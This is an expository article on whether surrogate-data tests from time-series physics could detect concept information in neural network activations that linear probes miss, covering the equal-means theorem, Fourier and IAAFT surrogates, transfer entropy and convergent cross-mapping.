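# Linear probes and nonlinear dependence: can surrogate tests show concept information in model activations that linear probes miss?

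## What a linear probe measures and what it can miss

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer represents the input as a long list of numbers called an activation. A language model computes an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, often with thousands of coordinates. The coordinates are unlabeled, so researchers need a way to test whether an activation contains information about a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence or whether a noun is singular or plural. They usually use a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the coordinates.

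A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can detect only some kinds of pattern. The correlation coefficient has a similar limit, and physicists who study time series built artificial "surrogate" data to test for the dependence it misses. We don't yet know whether such a test could reveal concept information that linear probes miss. No published study appears to have applied the physicists' standard surrogates to concept probing, so the evidence must come from related work in statistics and interpretability.

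### Training and scoring a probe

A probing experiment needs a set of inputs and a concept label for each, such as "singular" or "plural". Researchers run the inputs through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activation $h$ at a chosen layer. They then fit weights $w$ and an offset $c$ so that the score $w \cdot h + c$ predicts the label $z$. For a yes/no label, a logistic function turns the score into a probability, and training minimises the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability on the correct label falls. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted such classifiers at every layer of a network and introduced the name "probe". They also pointed out that the fitting problem is convex. Every local minimum is therefore a global one, so if a linear probe fails on plentiful data, the cause is not that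 training got stuck at a poor solution.

With thousands of coordinates and only a few hundred examples, though, a weighted sum can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test the probe on held-out data, examples that were not used to fit it. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of examples that land on the correct side of a threshold. Accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because if 90% of the nouns are singular, always guessing "singular" is already 90% accurate. Another measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn example with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly drawn example without it, with ties counting half. A score that is independent of the label has an expected AUROC of 0.5, whatever the balance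 of the classes.

A nonlinear probe can also use products or other nonlinear functions of the coordinates. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common design in which researchers fit a linear map and a small neural network to the same activations and treat a large performance gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. Without such a comparison, a poor linear result is ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, says that low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough.

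### Covariance, independence and mutual information

The covariance of two variables, $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = E[xy] - E[x]E[y]$, measures whether one tends to be above its average when the other is. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Independence is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. Two variables are independent if knowing one leaves the whole distribution of the other unchanged, not just its average.

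Independent variables have zero covariance, but zero covariance does not imply independence. Let $x$ take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability and let $y = x^2$. Then $E[xy] = E[x^3] = 0$ and $E[x] = 0$, so the covariance is zero, even though $x$ determines $y$ completely. Zero covariance does guarantee independence in some special cases, such as when the variables are jointly Gaussian or when each of the two variables takes only two values, but activations and labels need not satisfy such conditions.

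Mutual information measures dependence of any form. For an activation and a label it is

$$I(h;z) = H(z) - H(z \mid h),$$

where $H(z)$ is the entropy of the label, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and $H(z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. It equals zero exactly when the two are independent. In the example with $y = x^2$ it comes to about 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty there was about $y$.

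### The equal-means theorem

Suppose a share $p$ of the inputs has the concept. Write $\mu_1$ for the average activation over those inputs and $\mu_0$ for the average over the rest. A line of algebra gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,z) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

so the covariance between activation and label vanishes exactly when the two class means coincide. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this condition settles whether a linear probe can achieve anything at all. No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all the class means are equal. The convex losses include cross-entropy and squared error, so the theorem covers the ways in which people normally train probes.

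The average of a linear score over a class equals the score at that class's mean activation, so if the class means coincide, every class has the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score, so a probe whose scores vary does no better than one that always outputs that average. If the means differ, the covariance between activations and labels is nonzero, and ordinary least squares fits a nonzero slope that gives lower squared error than any constant output.

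A linear probe is correlational in the exact sense that it responds only to covariance between activation and label. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls probing correlational in a different sense, because it does not establish whether the network relies on what the probe finds. Belinkov's sense also covers nonlinear probes.

The information a linear probe misses can also be measured in bits. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses V-information, a restricted version of mutual information in which the remaining uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that a chosen family of predictors can reach. For linear probes, V-information is zero when the class means are equal, however large the full mutual information is. In practice the means usually differ somewhat, and a linear probe may recover part of the information and miss the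 rest.

### A worked example with two bits

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose also that the concept is whether $a$ and $b$ are equal.

| $a$ | $b$ | Equal? | Score $a+b$ | Rule: "equal" if $a+b>1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 | correct |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | correct |
| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | correct |
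| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 | wrong |

The two "equal" points average to (0, 0), and so do the two "unequal" points, so the covariance between the coordinates and the label is zero. A least-squares fit therefore has zero weights and predicts one half everywhere. A logistic probe with unlimited data makes the same prediction, and its cross-entropy is 1 bit, the same as guessing.

Yet $a$ and $b$ together determine the concept label. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, so its mutual information with the activation is also 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no label. Neither coordinate alone gives any information about the label. A probe that can use the product $ab$ classifies every case correctly.

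The last column of the table shows that a single threshold on a weighted sum classifies three of the four points correctly. This 75% is the best a linear rule can do here, because no straight line separates both "equal" corners from both "unequal" ones. It is higher than the 50% of a constant guess, which is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss. The mistake at (−1, −1) counts once towards accuracy, no matter how far that point lies on the wrong side, whereas cross-entropy increases with that distance. A logistic probe with the score $a+b-1$ makes the same three correct decisions, but its average cross-entropy is about 1.44 bits, more than the 1 bit for guessing, so training moves away from it. On a finite sample, random imbalances among the four points tilt the fitted line a little, and accuracy on fresh data can then be 25%, 50% or 75% by chance.

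AUROC is more reliable in this example, because it is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights. Reversing the signs of both $a$ and $b$ leaves the concept unchanged but reverses every weighted sum, so for each pair that the score ranks correctly there is another that it ranks wrongly. This result depends on the symmetry of the example, and He and colleagues note that equal means do not force every linear score to an AUROC of 0.5. For instance, if a score is always 0 when the concept is absent, and is 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise when the concept is present, both classes average zero but the AUROC is 0.75. An optimally fitted logistic probe still outputs a constant in such a case, so its AUROC is 0.5 on the data used to fit it.

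Conversely, a classifier can have perfect accuracy even though its cross-entropy is almost as bad as guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues describe one that always gives the correct label a probability barely above one half. A claim that a probe is "at chance" therefore needs to specify the measure.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. Among inputs with $b = +1$, the concept is whether $a = +1$, and a linear probe can classify it perfectly. Among inputs with $b = -1$, the relation is reversed, and the two relations cancel over the whole population. A researcher whose dataset happened to hold $b$ fixed would report a perfect linear encoding, but the probe would be wrong on every input with the other value of $b$.

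Trained networks may not resemble the two-bit example. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that directions for the exclusive-or of two features, which is the opposite of equality, commonly occur in real models. If a network has an extra coordinate that holds the product $ab$, the class means for the concept differ, and a linear probe will find it. The two-bit example shows that a linear probe can miss all the information about a concept, but we need experiments to find out how often real networks come close to that case.

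### Present, readable, used

Arguments about probes often run together three questions that have separate answers.

One question is whether the activation contains any information about the property, meaning that the mutual information between them is above zero. This condition is easy to meet because the input determines a property such as grammatical number. Any layer that preserves the input therefore contains all the information about that property, even if the network has done nothing with it.

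Another question is whether a linear probe can read the information. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this has a definite answer only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. Their best illustration is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white stones reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my" against "your" stones reached 99%. A stone is black exactly when "it belongs to the player to move" and "black is to move" are both true or both false, so its colour depends on whether two bits are equal.

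A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information to produce its output unless it is combined with an intervention on the activations. The network may not use information that a probe can read, and Belinkov describes work in which a probe recovered a property that was no help in the network's own task. A linear probe can also miss information that the network does use. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output stage. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while in some training runs a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. With 97 possible answers, 20% is far above chance, so the probe recovered some of the information, but it missed most of what the network was evidently using.

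Even an ordinary output layer can use information that a linear probe for the concept cannot. Ravfogel and colleagues consider four clusters of activations, one in each quadrant of a plane, arranged much like the two-bit example. A classifier that computes four weighted sums and picks the largest can identify the quadrant, which determines the concept.

### Why linear probes became the default

Researchers use linear probes partly because they take little compute to train and their training has a unique best loss. The larger reason is that a more flexible probe might compute the concept itself from other information in the activation, or memorise the training labels, in which case its success would reflect the probe rather than the activation. Belinkov reports this argument and a dissent by Pimentel and colleagues, who recommend using the most complex probe available to estimate how much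 information is present. Both positions are reasonable, since they concern different questions.

Saurez and colleagues also argue that parts of a transformer, including the final step from activations to word scores, apply linear maps to activations, so any feature the network passes through such a map must be linearly available to it. In their own division experiment, this guarantee no longer held once they replaced the linear output stage. The argument is also limited because transformers contain nonlinear stages between the linear ones.

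After linear methods succeeded, researchers began to use them by habit. The "linear representation hypothesis" is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. In their survey, Lee and colleagues note that researchers who don't try a nonlinear alternative can't rule out that one would have found more.

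### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

To judge whether a probe's score could be due to chance, researchers compare it with the scores expected under a null hypothesis, a precise statement that there is no relationship to find. For probes, this is usually that activation and label are independent. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

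Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true, and it depends heavily on the statistic. In the two-bit example, a test that compares class means with a 5% false-alarm rate will reject in roughly 5% of samples, just as it would if the activation carried no information. Larger samples do not help, because the statistic does not respond to the dependence in this example.

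Lee and colleagues observe that choosing a null hypothesis for activations takes strong assumptions about how they would look without the structure of interest. Independence is the wrong null hypothesis when testing for nonlinear dependence, because a difference between class means, which is a linear dependence, is enough to reject it. The null hypothesis has to include the linear dependence.

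## How Fourier surrogates isolate linear structure in time series

Physicists met this problem when they began to look for chaos in measured signals. A chaotic system follows a deterministic rule yet looks irregular, and researchers hoped to recognise one from statistics such as the estimated dimension of its trajectory. Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*, warn that linear random processes can produce data that these methods mistake for chaos. As a control, researchers compute the same statistic on artificial "surrogate" series that have the same linear correlations as the data, and check whether the real series gives a clearly different value.

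### The linear Gaussian null hypothesis

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals. The standard null hypothesis, which Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, trace to a 1992 paper by James Theiler and coworkers, is that the data come from a stationary linear Gaussian process. Each value in such a process is a weighted sum of earlier values and of random shocks:

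$$x_n = \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i x_{n-i} + \sum_{i=0}^{L} b_i \eta_{n-i},$$

where the shocks $\eta$ are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution. "Stationary" means that the statistical properties of the process do not change over time.

The mean, the variance and the autocorrelation (the correlation of the series with a copy of itself shifted by each possible lag) describe such a process completely. If the data contain any further pattern, the null hypothesis is false.

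The null hypothesis does not specify the weights $a_i$ and $b_i$. Schreiber and Schmitz prefer to give every artificial series the measured linear properties of the data directly, rather than estimate the weights and generate the series from the fitted model. Estimated weights never match the true ones exactly. Schreiber and Schmitz add that the data are, by construction, a very likely output of the fitted model, which biases the test against rejection.

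### Keeping the amplitudes and randomising the phases

The Fourier transform makes this easy. It rewrites a series of $N$ values as a sum of waves, each with a frequency $f$, an amplitude $A(f)$ (its height) and a phase $\phi(f)$ (the point in its cycle at which it starts). In Prichard and Theiler's notation, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Transform the series $x(t)$ to obtain $X(f) = A(f)e^{i\phi(f)}$.
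2. Draw a random angle $\psi(f)$ between 0 and $2\pi$ for each positive frequency, and set $\psi(-f) = -\psi(f)$.
3. Multiply each $X(f)$ by $e^{i\psi(f)}$. The phase becomes $\phi(f)+\psi(f)$ and the amplitude stays as it was.
4. Apply the inverse transform to obtain the surrogate series.

The symmetry in step 2 makes the surrogate real-valued. It also forces the angle at frequency zero to zero, so the surrogate keeps the mean of the data. This step is easy to get wrong, and Prichard and Theiler note an error in pseudocode that Theiler had published.

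The power spectrum is the squared amplitude $A(f)^2$ at each frequency. It survives because $e^{i\psi(f)}$ has absolute value one. The autocorrelation then survives too, by the Wiener–Khinchin theorem. For a series with zero mean, the theorem gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} x_t\, x_{t+\tau} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} A_k^2 \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\tau}{N}\right),$$

where $A_k$ is the amplitude at the $k$-th frequency. The phases do not appear on the right-hand side, so changing them has no effect on the left. The formula treats the series as a loop in which the last value is followed by the first. Theiler, Linsay and Rubin (1993), in *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*, stress that only this "circular" autocorrelation survives exactly, and the difference can cause false rejections.

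Roughly speaking, the algorithm keeps the amplitudes, which are the half of the numbers that describes linear structure, and replaces the phases with random values. This destroys the relations between phases. A sharp spike, for instance, requires waves of many frequencies to peak at the same moment, and random phases scatter those peaks over the whole record. Each value of the surrogate is a sum of many waves with unrelated phases, so by the central limit theorem its distribution is close to Gaussian.

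### Several series at once

A probe relates an activation to a label, so a test for a single series is not enough. Prichard and Theiler extended the algorithm to several series measured at the same time. The cross-spectrum of series $j$ and $k$ contains their correlations at every lag. At each frequency it is a complex number whose size is the product of the two amplitudes and whose angle is the difference between the two phases. Adding the same random angle $\psi(f)$ to both phases leaves that difference unchanged, which preserves every cross-correlation as well as every autocorrelation. *Detecting nonlinearity in multivariate time series* gives the same rule. Separate random angles for each series would remove the correlation between them from the surrogates, and a purely linear relation could make the test reject the null hypothesis.

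Prichard and Theiler tried the method on a 16-channel EEG of a resting volunteer, comparing the estimated dimension of the recording with that of 39 surrogates. When they used only the first few channels, the recording's estimated dimension was significantly lower, but it differed from some surrogates by only a few percent. They call the difference significant but not substantial. With a long enough recording, a surrogate test can detect nonlinear dependence that is too weak to matter in practice.

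Sometimes a test should randomise only one of the series. Schreiber and Schmitz describe a study of heart rate and breathing during sleep in which the researchers kept the breathing record unchanged and randomised the heart rate, preserving its autocorrelation and its correlation with breathing. Fourier surrogates cannot do this, so the researchers used a slow computer search to rearrange the heart-rate values until the correlations matched. The linear relation to breathing accounted for the coherent structure in the heart rate, but did not explain why the heart-rate record looked different when reversed in time.

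### Running the test

A surrogate test needs a statistic that responds to nonlinear structure. A common choice is the nonlinear prediction error. To predict the next value, the researcher takes the last few values, finds other moments in the record when the values were similar, and averages what came next. Another choice is the average of $(x_n - x_{n-\tau})^3$, which is sensitive to series that rise slowly and fall fast. This average should be near zero for linear Gaussian processes because they have the same statistics forwards and backwards in time.

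The researcher computes the statistic on the data, giving $T_0$, and on $K$ surrogates, giving $T_1,\dots,T_K$. If the null hypothesis is true, $T_0$ should be equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$ values. When large values count against the null hypothesis, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T_k \ge T_0\}}{K+1}.$$

A one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least 19 surrogates, because the smallest possible p-value with 19 is 1/20. A two-sided test needs 39. Schreiber and Schmitz prefer ranks to the common practice of measuring the gap between data and surrogates in standard deviations, because many nonlinear statistics are far from Gaussian. They also warn that tuning a statistic to the data makes the comparison unfair.

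Failing to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence of linearity. Schreiber and Schmitz tested 1,560 monthly values of the Southern Oscillation Index, a climate record, against 99 surrogates and found that its prediction error was not unusually low. They still think the underlying climate process is probably nonlinear, and that a single monthly series captures too little of it for the test to detect the nonlinearity.

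### A worked example: noise and its square

Let $x$ be a series of 1,024 independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, and let $y_t = x_t^2 - 1$. As in the earlier example with three values, $x$ determines $y$ completely but their covariance is zero. Because the draws are independent, the cross-correlation is also zero at all nonzero lags.

We can estimate the mutual information by sorting each series into eight bins of 128 values. A value of $x$ is equally likely to be in any of its eight bins, so its bin has an uncertainty of 3 bits. Knowing the bin of $y$ leaves two possible bins for $x$, one on each side of zero, which reduces the uncertainty to 1 bit. The mutual information between the binned series is therefore about 2 bits. Finer bins would give a higher figure.

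Adding the same random angles to the phases of $x$ and $y$ produces surrogate pairs that behave approximately like draws from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, for which zero correlation does imply independence. The mutual information should therefore fall almost to zero.

The estimate will not be exactly zero, because chance unevenness across the 64 combinations of bins looks like dependence. For independent variables, a standard approximation puts this bias at

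$$\frac{(8-1)^2}{2 \times 1024 \times \ln 2} \approx 0.035 \text{ bits}.$$

The surrogates should be near this value, or slightly above it because they also reproduce any small chance correlation in the sample. The real pair, at about 2 bits, would far exceed all of them. Researchers can also measure the bias directly. In *Estimating Predictability*, Paluš, Pecen and Pivka (1995) shuffled a series to destroy all dependence over time, and used the mutual information that remained as the "numerical zero" of their method.

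Let $y_t = x_t^2 - 1 + x_t$ instead, so that $y$ also has a linear relation to $x$. Their correlation is $\rho = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, and the surrogates keep it because both series receive the same random phase shifts. A Gaussian pair with this correlation has a mutual information of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2) \approx 0.29$ bits, so the surrogates retain roughly that much, apart from the effects of binning and bias. Only mutual information above this level is evidence of nonlinear dependence.

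In *Testing for Nonlinearity Using Redundancies*, Paluš made the same comparison for a sine wave with a little noise. A sine wave and its copy shifted by a quarter of a cycle are uncorrelated, but each value of one leaves at most two possible values for the other. In a record of 131,072 samples, mutual information at this lag was clearly above zero for the data and zero for the surrogates. A version of the statistic computed from correlations alone showed no significant difference between the data and the surrogates.

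### Static and dynamic nonlinearity

In the squared-noise example, $y$ cannot fall below −1, but its Fourier surrogates can. A test whose statistic depends on the shape of the distribution would therefore reject the null hypothesis whatever the relation between $x$ and $y$. Bins with equal counts avoid this problem because they use only the rank order of the values.

The same difficulty arises within a single series. Suppose a process is linear and Gaussian, but the instrument records a distorted version, $s_n = h(x_n)$. This is a static nonlinearity, because $h$ acts on each value separately. A dynamic nonlinearity is a nonlinear relation between values at different times. To show how misleading a static nonlinearity can be, Schreiber and Schmitz cubed the values of a linear process. The resulting series has dramatic bursts, but its autocorrelation and distribution of values fully explain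 them. Paluš passed a linear series through an exponential function, and a nonlinear statistic of the transformed series differed from its values for the surrogates by up to four standard deviations.

Amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform (AAFT) surrogates allow for such distortions. The algorithm replaces the data with Gaussian random numbers in the same rank order, randomises the phases of that series, and then rearranges the original values to match the rank order of the result. Each surrogate therefore contains exactly the same values as the data. The broader null hypothesis is that the data are an invertible distortion of a linear Gaussian process.

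The final reordering changes the power spectrum. Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, ran 300 tests on distorted linear series for which the broader null hypothesis was true. A test at the 5% level should have rejected that hypothesis in 5% of cases, but with AAFT surrogates it was rejected in 66%. Kugiumtzis, in *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity*, concluded that many marginal findings of nonlinearity in real data had been premature.

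Schreiber and Schmitz's solution was an iterative algorithm called IAAFT. It starts from a random shuffle of the data, restores the original Fourier amplitudes, restores the original values by rank, and repeats the last two steps until the order stops changing. In their experiment, about seven rounds brought the false rejection rate down to 5%. They warned that the procedure might converge only by adjusting the phases, which would put nonlinear structure into the surrogates and make real nonlinearity harder to detect.

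Räth and Monetti (2008), in *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases*, found that this does happen. They plotted each phase against the phase at the next frequency and saw clear patterns in both AAFT and IAAFT surrogates of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model. Räth, Gliozzi and colleagues (2012), in *Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series*, showed how much these patterns can affect test results. They tested X-ray brightness measurements of the galaxy Mrk 766 and more than a century of daily returns on the Dow Jones index. When they remapped the data to a Gaussian distribution and then used plain Fourier surrogates, the data's prediction error differed from that of the surrogates by up to eight standard deviations for the galaxy and six for the stock index. With AAFT and IAAFT surrogates, both differences were well below three standard deviations. Among the IAAFT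 surrogates of the galaxy data, those with stronger phase correlations had lower prediction errors (correlation −0.94).

Nobody knows the true process behind either record, so the disagreement between the tests does not by itself show which one is right. Laut and Räth (2016), in *Surrogate-assisted network analysis of nonlinear time series*, provide a better check by mixing a distorted linear series with known amounts of the Lorenz system. When the Lorenz system made up 20% of the mixture, a 5% test based on prediction error rejected the null hypothesis in 5.2% of cases with IAAFT surrogates, about the rate expected without any nonlinearity, and in 21.4% with plain Fourier surrogates of the remapped data. When the mixture contained no nonlinearity, the latter gave 7.6% false rejections, slightly too many but far fewer than the 23% for AAFT. Laut and Räth recommend remapping the data and then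 using plain Fourier surrogates, and their experiment supports this for weak nonlinearity. All three kinds of surrogate reliably detected the Lorenz system once it made up more than 60% of the mixture.

### Rejections with other causes

The null hypothesis combines several assumptions, and a rejection does not show which one failed. Stationarity is often the weakest. Schreiber and Schmitz added one large shock to an otherwise linear Gaussian series. In the surrogates, the resulting spike became many smaller ones spread over the whole record, and the test indicated nonlinearity at the 99% level.

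Surrogates can sometimes be made to change over time in the same way as the data. Schreiber and Schmitz did this for 1,500 daily returns on a German bond future whose volatility drifted, giving the surrogates the same moving average and moving variance as the data. A test with 19 surrogates then found no nonlinearity. Guarín, Delgado and Orozco (2011), in *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series*, randomise only the phases at high frequencies, so that slow changes remain in the surrogates. The cut-off frequency is a compromise, because if it is too high, the surrogates are almost copies of the data and the test cannot detect nonlinearity.

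A surrogate test can reject its null hypothesis even when each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus independent noise, if that noise is non-Gaussian. Paluš generated such series with squared or exponentiated Gaussian noise and found differences of up to six standard deviations between the series and their surrogates. Remapping the series to a Gaussian distribution did not remove these differences. The rejection is correct because the process is not linear and Gaussian, but each value still depends linearly on earlier ones.

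Harmless-looking processing can have a similar effect. Schreiber and Schmitz took an exponential distortion of a linear process, which satisfies the AAFT null hypothesis, and subtracted from each value the one five steps earlier. A test on the differences rejected the null hypothesis at the 99% level. This null hypothesis also excludes non-invertible distortions such as squaring, so a squared measurement of a linear process can look like dynamic nonlinearity.

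Even a series that satisfies every assumption can fail the test because the Fourier transform treats the record as a loop. If the last value is far from the first, the loop contains a jump, and randomising the phases spreads that jump over the surrogate as high-frequency roughness. In one 1,500-point linear series, Schreiber and Schmitz found that the jump accounted for only 0.45% of the total power but dominated the high frequencies. Shortening the record to 1,350 points so that its ends matched removed the problem. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) still lists mismatched ends among the method's difficulties.

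Surrogate tests are also unreliable for signals that stay correlated with themselves for a very long time. Theiler and colleagues tested a sine wave with added noise, which they count as linear, and the test rejected the null hypothesis with high confidence. When a record does not contain a whole number of cycles, the Fourier transform spreads the wave over neighbouring frequencies. Random phases then make these components drift in and out of step, so the surrogate lacks the steady oscillation of the original. Paluš, by contrast, regards the nonlinearity in his own noisy sine wave as real but "trivial", since the relation between a sine wave and its shifted copy is nonlinear even though a linear system can generate the wave.

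A second test, which compares the data and surrogates on a linear statistic, can often detect surrogates that fail to reproduce the data's linear properties. Kugiumtzis recommends this test, and Paluš uses his correlation-based measure for it. If the linear statistic also differs, the surrogates are faulty and the nonlinear result is unreliable. When Theiler and colleagues ran this check on smoothed brightness measurements of a white dwarf star, they found a small linear discrepancy and dismissed their initial evidence of nonlinearity. But the check can be too strict. Paluš generated one chaotic series from a known nonlinear system, and its surrogates failed the check, so a cautious researcher would have set aside a correct finding.

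A surrogate test for linearity cannot identify the source of a nonlinearity. Schreiber and Schmitz tested an electrical recording from inside the brain during an epileptic seizure, and its prediction error was lower than that of all 99 surrogates. But the error was more than half the typical size of the signal, which made low-dimensional chaos unlikely. They also could not rule out a static distortion as the cause of the result.

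## Transfer entropy, cross-mapping and the claim that correlation underestimates dependence

A surrogate test on two series needs a statistic that measures how strongly one depends on the other. Mutual information is one option, and researchers who also want the direction of the dependence often use transfer entropy or convergent cross-mapping. In *Linear and nonlinear causality in financial markets*, Ma, Prosperino and colleagues (2023) combined these two measures with Fourier surrogates and concluded that correlation misses nonlinear effects and therefore underestimates the causality between stocks. The parallel claim for neural networks would be that linear probes underestimate the concept information in activations, so it matters how well the argument works for stocks.

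### Transfer entropy

Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it can be high between two series that merely have a similar history. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed transfer entropy to deal with both problems. It measures how much the past of a series $Y$ improves prediction of the next value of $X$, beyond what the past of $X$ already provides:

$$T_{Y\to X} = \sum p\big(x_{t+1}, x_t^{(k)}, y_t^{(l)}\big)\,\log_2 \frac{p\big(x_{t+1}\mid x_t^{(k)}, y_t^{(l)}\big)}{p\big(x_{t+1}\mid x_t^{(k)}\big)}.$$

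Here $x_t^{(k)}$ stands for the last $k$ values of $X$ and $y_t^{(l)}$ for the last $l$ values of $Y$. If the past of $Y$ adds nothing, the fraction is always 1 and the transfer entropy is zero. With one past value of each series, the formula becomes

$$T_{Y\to X} = H(X_{t+1}\mid X_t) - H(X_{t+1}\mid X_t, Y_t),$$

which is the number of bits by which $Y_t$ reduces the remaining uncertainty about $X_{t+1}$.

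Schreiber tested transfer entropy on chains of simulated chaotic units in which each unit influenced only the next. At one coupling strength, the units settled into alternating regularly between two states. Each unit's state then revealed its neighbour's, so their mutual information was 1 bit, but the transfer entropy was zero because each unit's own past already determined its next state. In a simpler chain, the mutual information between one unit and the next unit's state one step later was zero, while the transfer entropy was positive in the direction of the coupling.

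Economists have long used a linear version of the same idea, called Granger causality. They fit one regression that predicts $X$ from its own past and another that also uses the past of $Y$, and take the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances:

$$F_{Y\to X} = \ln\frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon')},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error without $Y$ and $\varepsilon'$ the error with it. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that $F_{Y\to X} = 2\,T_{Y\to X}$ when all the variables are jointly Gaussian and both measures use natural logarithms. The entropy of a Gaussian distribution depends only on its covariances, and the two regressions already use all of those. For Gaussian data, then, transfer entropy contains nothing that linear regression would miss.

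*Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes transfer entropy as a nonlinear implementation of Granger causality. Transfer entropy does respond to nonlinear dependence, but it also responds to linear dependence. Suppose $y_t$ is a series of independent Gaussian draws with variance 1, and $x_{t+1} = y_t + \text{noise}$, where the noise is also Gaussian with variance 1. Knowing $y_t$ halves the error variance for $x_{t+1}$ from 2 to 1, so the transfer entropy from $y$ to $x$ is $\tfrac12\log_2 2 = 0.5$ bits. The dependence is linear, but the correlation between $x$ and $y$ on the same day is zero because $x$ depends on the previous day's $y$.

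Fourier surrogates keep correlations at every lag, so their transfer entropy in this example would also be about 0.5 bits, and the test would correctly find no nonlinearity. If we replace $y_t$ with $y_t^2 - 1$ in the rule for $x_{t+1}$, as in the earlier squared-noise example, the surrogates' transfer entropy falls almost to zero while the data's remains clearly positive. The data's transfer entropy is positive in both cases, so we need the comparison with surrogates to tell them apart.

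Transfer entropy can also fall as correlation rises, even in a linear system. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, analysed a linear system in which $y$ influences the next value of $x$. They compared the direct influence of $y$ (the response of $x$ to a typical fluctuation in $y$, relative to the noise) with the proportional increase in prediction error when the regression omits $y$. The second quantity equals the first multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $x$ and $y$, because when the two series are highly correlated, $x$ already contains most of what $y$ could add. In brain scans of ten people at rest, this effect made the Granger measure 39.4% lower than the direct influence.

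### Convergent cross-mapping

Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems*, designed cross-mapping for systems that follow a mostly deterministic rule. Their first example is a pair of simulated populations:

$$X(t+1) = X(t)\,[3.8 - 3.8X(t) - 0.02Y(t)],$$
$$Y(t+1) = Y(t)\,[3.5 - 3.5Y(t) - 0.1X(t)].$$

Starting from $X(1)=0.4$ and $Y(1)=0.2$, the two populations rise and fall together for a while, then move in opposite directions, then show no visible relation. Over 1,000 steps their correlation is 0.0054, although each constantly affects the other and the system is deterministic. Sugihara and colleagues call the temporary correlations "mirages".

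Because $X$ affects $Y$, the history of $Y$ contains information about $X$. Solving the second rule for $X(t)$ gives

$$X(t) = \frac{3.5 - 3.5Y(t) - Y(t+1)/Y(t)}{0.1}.$$

In the example, $Y(1)=0.2$ and $Y(2)=0.552$, and this formula recovers $X(1)=0.4$ from them. The first rule then gives $X(2)=0.9104$. Two successive values of $Y$ therefore determine $X$ exactly, although the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is almost zero.

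A researcher who does not know the rules can still exploit this relation by looking for moments when $Y$ behaved similarly. Sugihara and colleagues estimate $X$ from $Y$ as follows:

1. For each time $t$, form a vector from $E$ values of $Y$ with a fixed spacing $\tau$: $\big(Y(t), Y(t-\tau), \dots, Y(t-(E-1)\tau)\big)$.
2. Find the $E+1$ other times whose vectors are closest to it, at distances $d_1 \le d_2 \le \dots$
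3. Give the $i$-th of these times the weight $e^{-d_i/d_1}$, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take the weighted average of $X$ at those times as the estimate of $X(t)$.
5. Calculate the correlation between the estimates and the true values of $X$, known as the cross-map skill.
6. Repeat with longer and longer stretches of the record, and check whether the skill rises towards a plateau.

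If $Y$ can be used to estimate $X$, the inference is that $X$ affects $Y$, which is easy to get backwards. In the example, $X$ has the stronger effect, and estimates of $X$ from $Y$ converge faster than estimates of $Y$ from $X$.

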